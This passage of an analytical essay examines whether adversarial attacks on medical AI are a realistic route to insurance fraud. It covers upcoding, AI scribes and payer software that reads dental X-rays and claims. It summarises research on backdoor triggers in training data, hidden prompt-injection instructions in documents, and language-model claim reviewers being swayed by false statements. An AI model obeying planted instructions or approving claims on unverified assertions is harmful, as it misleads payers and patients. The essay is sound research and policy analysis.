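Gilmer and colleagues also complained that security papers only occasionally mention a real-world danger and almost never discuss it at length. Papers on medical AI often mention insurance fraud only briefly. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, write that insurers "could employ deep learning for approval of insurance claims", and that this would tempt people to commit fraud. Their experiments trained classifiers to resist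 perturbations and tested whether six radiologists found the resulting models easier to interpret. The training may well have improved the classifiers, but the study did not test whether insurers would use them to decide claims.

*Explainability Matters* (2021) describes a motive that doesn't fit its attack. Its threat description opens with an estimate that fraud may account for 3 to 15 percent of American health spending, and mentions insurers and practitioners who want higher payments. In the experiments, however, the attacker has special access to the model's training data and adds images that contain a hidden trigger. A dermatologist who bills an insurer would not normally have that access, and an employee of the company that builds the classifier might have it but would not earn the fee for removing a mole.

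*Medusa* goes further and calls its threat model "highly plausible", using fraudulent claims as the example. In experiments on pneumonia reports and diagnoses of edema, a buildup of fluid, the attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time under suitable settings. The paper offers that rate as a reason for health care providers to take the danger seriously. But the rate measures how often an altered image misleads the AI system once someone has submitted it. The experiments did not test whether a hospital or a public insurer would pay out on the resulting report.

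### Finlayson's concession and his reply

Finlayson, the scenario's lead author, answered his critics in an *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), published on the same day as the *Science* article. Asked whether adversarial attacks were the biggest concern about machine learning in health care, he replied "Nowhere close!" He also wrote that he did not think attacks on imaging systems were "that realistic today", because he could find no insurers or regulators using computer vision for approvals. He thus accepted that the scenario's first condition was not yet met.

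This is compatible with the *Science* article's remark that insurers were starting to require images, since an insurer can ask for a photograph and have a person look at it. Finlayson expected payers to adopt the technology once regulators had approved more of it for medical use. Even if payers have since done so, the objections to perturbation as a method of fraud would remain.

His reply to the objection that a cheat could simply send another patient's picture was more about conscience and law than technology. He thought doctors and companies would hesitate to send an insurer an overtly fraudulent image, but that many would be comfortable rotating or rescaling a picture, or "cherry-picking" the most favorable of the several they often take anyway. He cited in support Gilmer and colleagues, who define an adversarial example by the attacker's intention and do not require a computed pattern.

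This is convincing as a claim about people. In the survey of physicians from 2000, more than twice as many had changed a billing diagnosis as had recorded signs or symptoms the patient did not have. Choosing a photograph also avoids several of the skeptics' objections, because it costs almost nothing, requires no special software, and leaves an auditor with a genuine picture of the right patient's mole.

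But choosing the most suspicious of several photographs is a much weaker technique. Suppose a dermatologist takes five photographs of a doubtful mole, and the classifier has a 20 percent chance of labeling any one of them malignant. The chance that at least one gets that label is 67 percent. For a plainly harmless mole with a 1 percent chance per photograph, the chance is only about 5 percent. Both figures assume independent results, but photographs of the same mole are so alike that the real gain would be smaller. The dermatologist would also have to know which photograph the classifier would rate as most suspicious. Without access to the classifier, they could only guess, perhaps by sending the one that looks worst.

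Choosing among photographs is therefore a milder scenario than the original. The dermatologist in the preprint could get any harmless mole classified as malignant, while one who chooses among photographs gets a few more doubtful moles approved. Some of those approvals might be medically justified. Training a classifier to resist computed perturbations would offer little protection, since nobody has altered the picture.

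Rotation is closer to the original attack because the attacker has to search for an angle that changes the answer, using either the insurer's classifier or a good surrogate. Finlayson acknowledged that doing this effectively could require advanced software. A doctor who runs such a search knows what it is for, which weakens the argument that people would feel comfortable doing it.

This problem is more serious for computed perturbation, which is too deliberate for a doctor who only wants to present a case favorably and too much trouble for a thief willing to submit an image of another patient's melanoma. The most likely user is a thief whose insurer has good identity checks. The preprint predicted this situation, but the FAQ gives no further reason to expect it.

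Even the milder version works only if a payer lets a classifier influence payment. Finlayson wrote that he and his colleagues had shifted their focus away from images partly because of criticism of the preprint. He thought their argument was stronger when applied to the software that insurers already used for first-pass decisions on claims, and to the billing codes that providers already adjusted to get past it.

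## Gaming of billing codes and notes, and whether it counts as an attack

In the *Science* article, Finlayson and colleagues treat an insurer's fraud detector as the model and the provider's codes and notes as its input. They write that "less formalized adversarial practice is extremely common" in health care. If they are right to count this practice as a kind of adversarial attack, the mole scenario only requires people to manipulate photographs as they already manipulate codes and notes.

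### What upcoding is worth

Upcoding can involve a real patient and a correct diagnosis. An American doctor bills an office visit by an established patient under one of five codes, from 99211 for the simplest visit to 99215 for the longest or most complex. Suppose a doctor has 4,000 of these visits a year and bills 400 of them at the fourth level when the facts support only the third. *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, from the health care data company Trilliant Health, gives $10 to $40 as a modest price difference between codes. At that difference, the doctor gains $4,000 to $16,000 a year, and a health system with 1,000 such doctors gains $4 million to $16 million. None of the claims would look strange on its own, because by 2023 doctors' offices were billing 45 percent of these visits at the fourth level.

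Dai, Kvedar and Polsky's *Policy brief* (2025) points out that upcoding means different things under different payment systems. A hospital often receives a fixed sum for an inpatient stay, which rises if it records certain complications. A Medicare Advantage plan receives more from the government for members with more serious diagnoses, so the insurer gains directly from exaggeration. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites a MedPAC finding that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans.

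Providers mostly learn which codes work by trial and error. Clinicians told Finlayson that insurers gave no useful feedback on denials and that several codes often fit the same diagnosis or procedure. After a denial, a billing clerk can try another combination of codes and remember which one is accepted. Even scrupulous doctors have a reason to learn which codes cause trouble, because billing problems reduce their revenue. In *Denial a Day Keeps the Doctor Away*, Gottlieb, Shapiro and colleagues used records of denials and resubmissions to estimate this loss at 18 percent of revenue from Medicaid, the public program for people on low incomes, 4.7 percent from Medicare and 2.4 percent from commercial insurers.

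In the *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, Finlayson writes that this guesswork is arguably already an attack, though "a fairly boring one from a technical point of view". He expected it to become less boring because some providers were investing in software to search for the codes that pay best.

### A true code that caused denials

One example in the *Science* article involves no false statement. Metabolic syndrome is a cluster of conditions, including high blood pressure, high blood sugar and unhealthy levels of fat in the blood, that together raise the risk of heart disease and diabetes. According to Finlayson and colleagues, the Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, advised providers on its website to bill for the component diseases instead of metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse a claim for the syndrome.

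Finlayson and colleagues illustrate the effect with two versions of a claim. The first lists metabolic syndrome, heart disease and obesity, and the insurer denies it. The second replaces metabolic syndrome with high blood pressure, high cholesterol and high triglycerides, and the insurer approves it. Both versions could truthfully describe the same patient. They place such coding advice in a "gray zone" between fraud and good practice, since it may help patients get care as well as help doctors get paid.

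The example is weaker as evidence about machine learning. A simple rule that rejects two codes in combination would produce the same denial, and Finlayson and colleagues do not show that a learned model was involved. American billing also stopped using that code system in 2015. The example does show that a respectable professional body publicly told its members how to avoid a known trigger for denials.

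### The definition that makes this an attack

Finlayson counts billing manipulation as an adversarial attack by using the broad definition from Gilmer and colleagues, in which what matters is that an adversary supplied the input. Any method of shaping data to influence an algorithm can then qualify, including a clerk's guesswork. Image researchers had become used to thinking of an adversarial example more narrowly, as a tiny computed perturbation.

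The idea is older than the work on images. Finlayson and colleagues trace it to *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), which studied spam filters. Early filters added up the evidence from the words in an email. Spammers responded by inserting innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation, and when engineers adjusted the filters, spammers found new tricks.

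Dalvi and colleagues modeled spam filtering as a game. The filter scores each email and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the score back under the threshold, and makes them only if their cost, W, is less than the value to the spammer of getting the email through, ΔU.

The same arithmetic applies to the metabolic syndrome claim, here with invented numbers. Suppose a payer's software denies any claim that scores above 5. Obesity contributes 2 points, heart disease 1 and metabolic syndrome 3, for a total of 6. Replacing metabolic syndrome with high blood pressure and high cholesterol, at half a point each, lowers the total to 4. The change takes a clerk a few seconds and gains the provider the whole payment.

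Dalvi and colleagues' work is an imperfect fit for billing. They mention fraud detection among several fields with similar arms races, but their experiments used only spam, and they assumed that the spammer knows exactly how the filter works. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to get past it, which is closer to the billing clerk's position.

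A more serious difference is that the 2004 model's equations allow only spammers to change their emails, so the model doesn't cover an honest person who rewrites a harmless message because the filter keeps blocking it. Medical billing may involve many such people, and a definition that requires an adversary to supply the input gives no way to decide whether they are adversaries.

### Slee's objection

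In *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, the writer Tom Slee (2019) distinguishes attacks, which make a model give a wrong answer in place of a right one, from workarounds, which honest people use to get a right answer when the model would otherwise give a wrong one. His example is welfare caseworkers in Ontario whose employer introduced software to decide what clients should receive. The legal scholar Jennifer Raso found that the caseworkers became expert at entering data so that the software's decisions matched their own reading of the clients' needs and the law.

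Researchers in a laboratory know the right answer for each image, so they can tell an attack from a workaround. In practice, the dermatologist and the insurer may not know whether a doubtful mole is malignant. If the dermatologist changes the input and the classifier switches to "malignant", nobody can say whether the change corrected an error or caused one. Finlayson and colleagues had argued that this uncertainty could let cheats hide among borderline cases. Slee argues that it also means some of the supposed cheats may be right, and he objects to Finlayson and colleagues' proposed check for altered images because it would stop justified workarounds as well as fraud.

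He also thinks the broad definition covers too much. If any attempt to influence a model's output is an attack, then writing an appealing résumé is an attack too. He thinks that treating billing as a security problem, with the provider as the likely attacker, takes the insurer's side in a dispute over money.

I find this persuasive for a single doubtful case, but less so for a few hundred of them.

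If doctors mostly use workarounds to correct errors, later biopsies and laboratory tests should tend to support the workarounds. Payers and doctors also define errors differently. If an insurance policy excludes treatment for metabolic syndrome, software that denies the claim is correct under the contract. But when a crude rule blocks blood pressure treatment that the policy covers, leaving out the metabolic syndrome code corrects an error.

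Slee would prefer to analyze billing as a game in which every party responds to the others' incentives. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026) takes roughly this approach. It treats a provider's best response to a payment rule as part of the environment and searches for rules that still work after providers adapt, so a payer designing a rule this way doesn't have to decide who the attacker is.

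### Doctors who bend the rules for patients

The best evidence that many doctors see themselves as correcting insurers' errors is a survey cited by Finlayson and colleagues, *Physician manipulation of reimbursement rules for patients* (Wynia et al., 2000). The survey was mailed in 1998 to a random national sample of 1,124 practicing physicians, of whom 720 (64 percent) replied. Of those who replied, 39 percent admitted to exaggerating, changing a diagnosis or inventing symptoms for a patient's benefit, not counting those who did it only rarely. More than half of this group said they did it more often than five years earlier.

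Physicians who believed that good care requires gaming the system had 3.67 times the odds of using these tactics, after adjustment for other factors. The odds were 2.44 times as high for physicians whose patients had asked them to deceive insurers, 1.69 times as high for those who felt pressed for time, and 1.60 times as high for those with more than a quarter of their patients on Medicaid. The Medicaid result fits Gottlieb and colleagues' finding that Medicaid causes doctors the most billing trouble. Worry about prosecution made no detectable difference.

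A later analysis of the same survey, *Impact of Managed Care on Physicians' Decisions to Manipulate Reimbursement Rules*, concludes that physicians were responding to competing pressures from patients, payers and workload, not just acting on their own values. Insurers' own staff sometimes helped. One doctor told *Medical Economics*, a magazine for physicians, about a 45-minute call to an insurer over a CT scan. The clerk finally said that "headache" would get the scan approved, and they settled on that.

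The survey is limited evidence for either side. Physicians reported their own conduct, and a third of the sample did not answer. It asked only about care the physician considered necessary, so it cannot show how many doctors upcode for profit. Many of the reviewers these doctors misled in 1998 would also have been human. "Workaround" is a generous word for reporting a symptom the patient doesn't have, which is a lie even if the patient needs the treatment.

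Readers may also sympathize with the physician in the *Science* article's opioid example. Finlayson and colleagues write that insurers had begun to use predictive models to refuse opioid prescriptions to patients or doctors with high risk scores. They imagine a physician who is certain her patient desperately needs OxyContin, a strong opioid, and knows the model will refuse it. She types a computed pattern of codes or phrases into the record to guarantee approval.

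In the paper's illustration, the model rates the risk of opioid abuse as high when the note mentions "back pain and chronic alcohol abuse", but low when the note is altered to say "lumbago" and "chronic alcohol dependence". Lumbago is an older word for low back pain, and psychiatrists traditionally regarded alcohol dependence as more serious than abuse. The new wording should therefore worry a careful reader at least as much as the old, so a model that lowers its rating is responding to something other than the patient's risk.

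The physician may well be right about her patient. But her certainty isn't proof, and a doctor who sells prescriptions could use the same words. The example also depends on her having a tool that shows which synonyms change the score, which few doctors would have had in 2019.

### Where the law draws the line

American courts look at whether the claim was false and what the provider knew, so influencing a payer's software is not in itself illegal. The False Claims Act, the main civil law against cheating federal programs, makes a provider liable for knowingly submitting a false claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the government does not have to prove specific intent to defraud. It can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each claim. A separate law makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully carry out a scheme to defraud a public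 or private health plan.

A doctor may lawfully appeal a denial, argue with the insurer and describe true findings in the wording of the insurer's policy. Aggressive coding is also lawful if it means choosing the highest-paying code that an accurate record supports. Trilliant Health calls maximizing payment by legitimate means a fiduciary obligation of a health system's officers. Fraud begins when a provider knowingly or recklessly claims something that the facts don't support. Inventing a symptom is fraud even when the doctor does it to help the patient. Exaggerating severity is harder to prove, because severity is partly a matter of judgment.

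Leaving out the metabolic syndrome code is probably lawful unless the payer requires a complete list of diagnoses or the omission makes the claim misleading. Much the same is probably true of the opioid prescriber's synonyms, but codes for conditions her patient doesn't have would be false statements. Finlayson and colleagues say that adding computed noise to a picture would be "overt fraud". The broad definition of an attack therefore covers both legal conduct and conduct for which a doctor could be imprisoned.

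Several of the largest recent cases concern insurers. Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million to settle Justice Department allegations of fraudulent coding in Medicare Advantage. In March 2026, Aetna agreed to pay $117.7 million over upcoding allegations, and in May Massachusetts sued UnitedHealthcare for allegedly defrauding the state's Medicaid program of $100 million. Settlements do not prove the allegations, but these cases support Slee's complaint that insurers, not just providers, also have a motive to manipulate records.

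### What AI scribes have done to billing

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note, and some products also suggest billing codes. Higher bills can be expected even if nobody games the system, because busy doctors leave out long-standing conditions and understate how complicated a decision was. A fuller note may support a higher code that the doctor could have claimed all along. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* found that many clinicians valued scribes less for speed than for complete notes, help with coding, and capturing the language payers require.

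The most careful measurement so far found that AI scribes had a small effect on billing. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, compared 698 physicians at the University of California San Francisco who adopted an AI scribe with 867 who did not, over 1.2 million visits. They measured billing in relative value units, which Medicare uses to price services. Adopters billed 1.81 more units a week than the comparison group, worth $3,044 a year at Medicare's rates, and insurers did not deny their claims more often.

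Adopters also saw 0.8 more patients a week, which may explain much of the gain. The increase per visit was only 0.04 units, or about $1.30. The physicians chose whether to adopt a scribe. Holmgren and colleagues could not tell whether the extra billing reflected more care, more accurate coding or upcoding.

Other figures are larger but harder to interpret. Dai and colleagues cite numbers from Riverside Health in Virginia, published by the company that makes its scribe. Physicians' billed work rose by 11 percent, and the number of diagnoses per visit that raise Medicare Advantage payments rose by 14 percent. Trilliant Health examined six health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes and found that the share of established patients' visits billed at the top two levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points between 2018 and 2024. The analysis had no comparison group, the period began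 before most scribes were introduced, and the rules for choosing a code changed in 2021.

Health systems with similar incentives and software could drift toward the same billing patterns without any agreement, and a doctor who signs whatever the software suggests might be reckless without conspiring with anybody. Trilliant Health is therefore too quick to call fraud an unlikely explanation on the grounds that it would require a conspiracy among vendors or among doctors in unrelated systems.

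The strongest sign of overstated diagnoses comes from insurers. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analyzed hospital claims for Blue Health Intelligence, the data arm of the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers. They looked at anemia caused by blood loss in childbirth, a diagnosis that can increase the payment for a delivery. At hospitals where the diagnosis had grown fastest, it rose from 4.0 percent of maternity admissions in spring 2022 to 12.3 percent in early 2025. Transfusions, a common treatment, rose only from 0.8 to 1.2 percent. Wennberg and colleagues estimated the extra spending on this diagnosis at $22 million.

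Some of the increase could be hospitals catching up. The fast-growing hospitals started at about half the rate of the others, which recorded the diagnosis in 7.9 percent of admissions, and doctors treat many milder cases with iron. But the fast-growing hospitals finished well above the others, whose rates had barely changed. One insurer also audited maternity cases at an extreme outlier, where the share with the diagnosis had risen from 2.9 to 23.5 percent, and found that fewer than 20 percent met the clinical criteria. If the audit was fair, most of those codes were not corrections in Slee's sense.

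The evidence that AI caused the increase is much weaker. Wennberg and colleagues note that the rise coincided with the spread of scribes and coding software, but they did not compare hospitals with and without the tools. The insurers' broader estimate, that AI-enabled coding added $2.3 billion to spending over three years, has the same weakness. In *Payer study* (2026), from HFMA, an association of health care finance managers, a provider-side expert said the increase reflected better documentation.

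The American Hospital Association attributes more intensive coding to older and sicker patients and to simpler cases moving out of hospitals. Those changes may explain a gradual national trend, but they hardly explain why anemia after childbirth tripled at some hospitals and stayed flat at others. There may be less disagreement in private. According to Advisory Board (2026), Caroline Pearson, who heads the Peterson Health Technology Institute, said that investors, health plans and providers had all told her that scribes were increasing coding intensity. Even if scribes do have that effect, the more intensive coding can still be accurate.

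### How payers have responded

Payers are already acting without waiting for better evidence. In October 2025, Cigna began automatically lowering many claims for the two highest visit levels by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the original code. One of Aetna's Medicaid plans has applied similar reviews. Medicare already reduces payments to Medicare Advantage plans to account for intensive coding. Insurers can also cut their base rates in their next negotiation with a health system.

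Dai and colleagues call this a coding arms race and expect the early gains from scribes to disappear. A clinic that codes modestly may end up worse off, because it will face the lower rates without having earned the extra revenue. The American Hospital Association complains that insurers often downcode claims without reading the medical record and often reverse the decision on appeal. If a program keeps reducing an honest doctor's claims, the doctor has a stronger reason to write notes with that program in mind.

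In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026), three commercial language models wrote letters asking insurers to approve treatment in 45 test scenarios, and all three averaged above 97 percent on a scoring guide. The best model stood out mainly because its letters addressed particular insurers' likely reasons for denial. Using a model this way is advocacy if the facts in the letter are true, and it is also an easy way to fit a document to an insurer's criteria.

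### Whether wording sways models that review claims

If a language model reads the claim, providers might also influence it through the text. Such models make many mistakes even without manipulation. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six models and found that they correctly decided whether to pay medical claims only 65 to 74 percent of the time, which was worse than for any other type of insurance tested. With error rates that high, many of the changes that reverse a decision would be workarounds for the model's mistakes.

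*The Follow-Up Effect* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as reviewers of refunds, insurance claims and similar requests, but not medical claims. The requests lacked a required piece of evidence, so the models should have refused them. Arguments, emotional appeals and insults raised wrong approvals by at most 3.1 percentage points. An unverified statement that the missing evidence existed raised wrong approvals by 5.7 to 22.1 points when the models' step-by-step reasoning was off. The statement also had a larger effect on most models when it came in a separate message.

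The strongest model in the study, GPT-6.1-Sol, approved none of these requests, although it had helped select them. For three of the four other model families, an instruction to treat everything the customer writes as unverified kept the rate of wrong approvals after a denial at or below 5.2 percent in the main test. The models were most vulnerable to plain false statements, which any dishonest claimant can make without knowing how a model works. This supports the skeptics' view that simple lies are more worth the effort than technical tricks.

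*AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) comes close to testing Slee's point. It tested how GPT-4o, an older model, responded to a clinician's opinion on medical questions. When the opinion came with supporting reasons but no claim of authority, the model changed 31.2 percent of its correct answers to wrong ones and corrected 93.5 percent of its wrong answers. A payer that made its model ignore clinicians' explanations would block some deception but also lose many corrections.

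Errors can also spread without anyone trying to deceive the payer. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, had one model add an unconfirmed diagnosis to hospital notes and asked others to summarize the patient's stay. The main model they tested repeated the addition in 24.6 percent of cases when the diagnosis was related to the patient's illness and 16.1 percent when it was not, nearly always describing it as a possibility. A clinician who checked a sample of 24 additions thought only 14 were unsupported, so the exact rates are uncertain. Calling a diagnosis possible offers less protection than it seems to, because American coding rules generally let a hospital bill a diagnosis that is still "possible" at discharge as if it were established.

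Hidden instructions are much harder to defend as workarounds. These are commands in a document that a language model reads but a person is unlikely to notice. *Vulnerability of large language models to prompt injection when providing medical advice*, a simulation study in JAMA Network Open, found that planted instructions could make commercial models give dangerous recommendations, even models with advanced safeguards. The study tested medical advice, not claims review, but a claims system might share the weakness.

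People use hidden instructions when a program can affect whether they get something they want. Search Engine Journal reports a study that found hidden instructions in roughly 1 percent of 196,682 résumés, and a case in which an American court sanctioned a plaintiff for including them in a filing. Slee used the example of an appealing résumé to show that influencing a model can be innocent. A résumé with hidden instructions is different because the applicant is also concealing something from the employer.

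### From codes to images

The evidence on billing codes and notes strongly supports one part of the image scenario, the motive. Many doctors will misstate facts to obtain coverage, some institutions record more serious diagnoses than the evidence supports, and providers and payers adapt to changes in each other's behavior. At least some doctors and institutions would probably be dishonest with photographs too if payers asked for them.

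The record contains much less evidence about method. Providers write the codes and notes themselves, under rules that leave room for judgment, so they can easily make a favorable choice and excuse it. Altering a photograph after it is taken is a separate act that is hard to explain as clinical opinion. Billing clerks can also learn from thousands of denials and resubmissions, while a dermatologist who submits a few photographs a week would learn slowly. In the terms used by Dalvi and colleagues, the cost W of a change is close to zero for a code and considerably higher for an image, even if the payment is the same.

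With images, the closest equivalent to creative coding is choosing the most favorable photograph. Providers have little reason to compute a perturbation as long as a code or a sentence in the notes will bring in the same money.

AI-written notes could change that calculation. As fluent and complete notes become easy to produce, they become less convincing, and payers may ask for more evidence that the doctor did not write, such as a blood count or a photograph. More money would then depend on images, and providers who could no longer get paid by adjusting the text would have more reason to tamper with the images.

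## Where software reads images to decide claims today

In March 2019 Finlayson could find no insurer or regulator that used computer vision to approve claims. That October, Delta Dental of Michigan agreed to build NovoHealth Dental, software that reads dental X-rays, into its claims processing system, according to Insurance Daily News' *Delta Dental of Michigan Utilizes NovoHealth Dental* (2019). Dentistry is still the clearest case of a payer using software to interpret images. Two large public programs, India's hospital insurance scheme and a Medicare pilot called WISeR, also automate some approvals, but as far as their published descriptions show, their software reads documents, not scans.

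### Dental X-rays in the United States

Dental insurance suits this kind of software because some of its payment rules depend on what a program can measure on an X-ray. Scaling and root planing, for example, is a deep cleaning below the gum line for people with gum disease. The disease destroys the bone around the teeth, so an insurer may refuse to pay if the X-ray shows too little bone loss. A dentist who bills for deep cleanings on healthy gums would want the software to detect disease that isn't there, much as the dermatologist in the mole scenario wants it to detect melanoma.

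NovoDynamics' 2024 press release, *Delta Dental of Michigan Clinicians Confirm NovoHealth Dental AI Achieves Exceptional Accuracy*, reports that the program has screened deep-cleaning claims sent to the insurer and its affiliates in two other states since 2023. When the X-ray and other evidence look too weak, the program flags the claim and sends it to a clinician, who decides whether to deny it. In a ten-month pilot, the program screened more than 120,000 claim lines (single items on a bill).

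The release strongly implies, but does not state, that the insurer pays unflagged claims without anyone looking at them. NovoDynamics explains that a credentialed clinician must review a claim before a dental insurer can deny it on clinical grounds. No such rule applies to approvals, and insurers receive far more claims than their staff can read, so they typically make spot checks. The insurer's chief science officer, Jeffery Johnston, says in the release that the software's accuracy makes a compelling case for "helping to select which dental claims to review". Even if the software only selects claims for review, a dishonest dentist would gain as much from having a claim passed over as from having it formally approved.

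The company's main accuracy figure is of little help in judging the risk of fraud. Clinicians agreed with more than 86 percent of the program's recommendations to deny, and the company compares this with a separate study in which dental clinicians agreed with their own earlier diagnoses 84 percent of the time. Because the 86 percent figure covers only flagged claims, it does not measure how many unsupported claims the program let through, which a dishonest dentist would want to know.

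Overjet, another vendor, makes broader claims about its product. In a post for insurers, Overjet (2023) offered to automate approval of claims that meet an insurer's own guidelines, across more than 350 procedure codes. In slides for a National Academies event, the company states that the product "Automates claims approval with AI review". Dentistry33's *Overjet launches the next evolution of Insurance Intelligence Platform*, which carries a company announcement, also describes automatic approval of claims that meet the guidelines, while dental consultants review others. According to the announcement, insurers can approve claims five times faster on average.

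Overjet's sales page, *AI*, is more cautious and says that the software "instantly recommends approval", which could still leave the decision to an employee. Some insurers may well let the product approve claims while others ask staff to confirm. Overjet also says that the platform speeds up decisions for more than 100 million members. That figure counts people with insurance, most of whom will not have an X-ray in dispute in a given year. Neither vendor says how many claims its software approved with no person involved.

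The uses are spreading beyond gum disease. Overjet describes a dental insurer that began with deep cleanings and then added molar extractions. For extractions, the software helps measure how much of the tooth is covered by bone. Insurers generally pay more for removing a tooth buried in bone than for one that has come through the gum, so this measurement can help show which billing code applies. Upcoding an extraction would then require an X-ray that supports the higher code.

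In Dentistry33's *Insurance companies exploiting AI*, one dentist complains that insurers use AI to calculate from an X-ray whether enough tooth remains to deny a crown, and another complains that no clinician reviews their claims. This is weak evidence, because the conversation appears on a page promoting a product and the excerpted complaints name no insurer. If the complaints are accurate, some insurers are ignoring the rule on denials that NovoDynamics describes.

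Automated reading probably makes careless fraud harder, because it often checks claims that nobody would otherwise review. In an invented example, a dentist bills for 100 deep cleanings on patients with healthy gums and attaches their real X-rays. If the insurer spot-checks 5 percent of claims, a clinician sees about five of them. If software reads every X-ray and catches 90 percent of the unsupported claims, a clinician sees about 90. The software therefore gives the dentist a reason to send images that show bone loss, whereas under spot checks most of the real X-rays would have gone unreviewed.

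This fits the prediction by Finlayson and colleagues that better checking would push cheats toward manipulating images, but it does not show that they would choose computed perturbations. The dentist could instead attach another patient's X-ray or retouch the edge of the bone, and the way X-rays are usually submitted would make either fairly easy. NovoDynamics says that many dental offices attach X-rays as low-quality screenshots, which its software can still read. A screenshot normally lacks the original file's data about the patient, date and machine, so the insurer has less to check.

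### India's hospital insurance scheme

Ayushman Bharat Pradhan Mantri Jan Arogya Yojana (AB PM-JAY) is a public scheme that pays for hospital treatment in India. Its administrator, the National Health Authority, processes nearly 50,000 claims a day across more than 1,900 treatment packages. The scheme auto-adjudicated 15 to 20 percent of claims as of April 2026, according to a health ministry release reported in ANI's *National Health Authority invites innovators to join AB PM-JAY auto-adjudication Hackathon 2026* (2026). That share comes to between 7,500 and 10,000 claims a day, or around three million a year if the rate holds. By comparison, NovoDynamics' pilot handled about 400 claim lines a day.

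India has a much higher volume of automated claims payment than American dentistry, but its software seems to do a different job. *Reimagining healthcare through AI-powered claims adjudication*, a case study from the consultancy EY, describes an engine that checks claims using text recognition, language models and other machine learning. The engine checks that the mandatory documents are present, appear authentic and refer to the right patient, and that the treatment makes clinical sense under the government's guidelines. The case study mentions "complex medical imagery" among the material that human reviewers used to handle, but it does not describe the engine diagnosing from a scan.

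It is also unclear how much the engine decides alone. EY says the scheme keeps a "human in the loop" and that AI complements professional judgment. This could mean a person confirms every payment, or only that staff handle difficult cases and audit the rest. The ministry's 15 to 20 percent may therefore include claims that a person looked at briefly. The National Health Authority's *PMJAY Auto Adjudication Hackathon* describes adjudication as still "largely manual", with in-house automation for select high-volume packages.

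That page invites outside developers to a hackathon, and it shows what the authority wanted but apparently did not yet have. There were three problems. The first was to classify documents, extract their contents and check them against treatment guidelines, which is close to what the existing engine does. The second was to interpret medical images, compare the findings with the hospital's report, and check that both fit the condition, stage and timeline in the claim. The third was to detect forged documents from signs such as mismatched fonts, inconsistent metadata, duplicated signatures or seals, and spliced images.

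Participants received data on April 14, 2026, and had to submit their work by April 27. At the final in Bengaluru in May, BiltIQ AI won the radiology problem and Sopa Claims won the forgery problem, according to Medical Dialogues' *AB PM-JAY Hackathon 2026* (2026). Each first prize was 500,000 rupees, and winners could work with the authority on further development and deployment. A prototype built in two weeks would need much more work before it could decide thousands of claims a day, and the announcement did not say that the authority had adopted any of the tools.

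The tool described in the radiology problem would assist a human adjudicator, who would still decide the claim. An adjudicator who can read scans might notice that a "fractured" bone looks intact. But the National Health Authority wants the tool to "help adjudicators understand the image contents", which suggests that many of them cannot easily read a scan without it. Those adjudicators would struggle to notice when a perturbed image had caused the software to report a fracture that isn't there. If the authority deploys such a tool, its protection against manipulated images will depend on whether the adjudicators are trained to read scans.

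The forgery problem covers altered text, copied seals and spliced pictures, which are ordinary document fraud. None of these resembles a computed perturbation. The authority may just have asked for help with the fraud it sees most often.

### Prior authorization in American medical insurance

AI is common in American health insurance, but most of what insurers disclose about it has little to do with reading scans. A 2025 survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body for state regulators, found that 84 percent of 93 health insurers in 16 states used AI or machine learning in some form. That figure does not show how many use it on images.

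Medicare Advantage plans already use AI in prior authorization, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Patient advocates allege that some of these decisions came from AI alone. TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model* reports that Cohere Health, whose customers include the large insurer Humana, claims to automate up to 90 percent of prior authorization requests. The actual share could be much lower, and automating a request may involve little more than checking that the paperwork is complete.

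WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) is better documented because it belongs to traditional Medicare. CMS launched the pilot in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, with one technology company handling each state. It covers services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. In *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, KFF expected a modest effect in the first year, partly because relatively few patients use these services.

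A doctor can ask for approval in advance or treat the patient first and have the claim held for review. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* lists what a request should contain, including diagnosis codes, recent visit notes, previous treatments and relevant laboratory or imaging results. The company checks this material against Medicare's existing coverage rules, usually within three days. An approval lasts 120 days. If the company refuses, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as they like.

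The fullest account of the software comes from Humata Health, which handles Oklahoma. *A 2026 Roadmap for Collaborative AI*, its slide presentation with the insurer Highmark, describes the process. The software uses text recognition to extract clinical information from the submitted documents. It selects the relevant Medicare policy, matches the information to the policy's criteria, and recommends a decision. If it recommends approval, there is "no human review", according to the slides, and the approval letter goes out automatically. This takes four to five minutes on average. If it recommends refusal, the case goes to a Highmark nurse and, if the nurse agrees that it fails the criteria, to a medical director.

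The slides describe no step in which software interprets a scan. Suppose a surgeon wants to inject cement into a fractured vertebra, one of the procedures WISeR covers, and sends the notes along with a radiologist's report of an MRI scan. According to Humata's description, the software would look for words in the report that describe the fracture. A dishonest surgeon would do better to change the report than to perturb the MRI, because the software would never examine the MRI.

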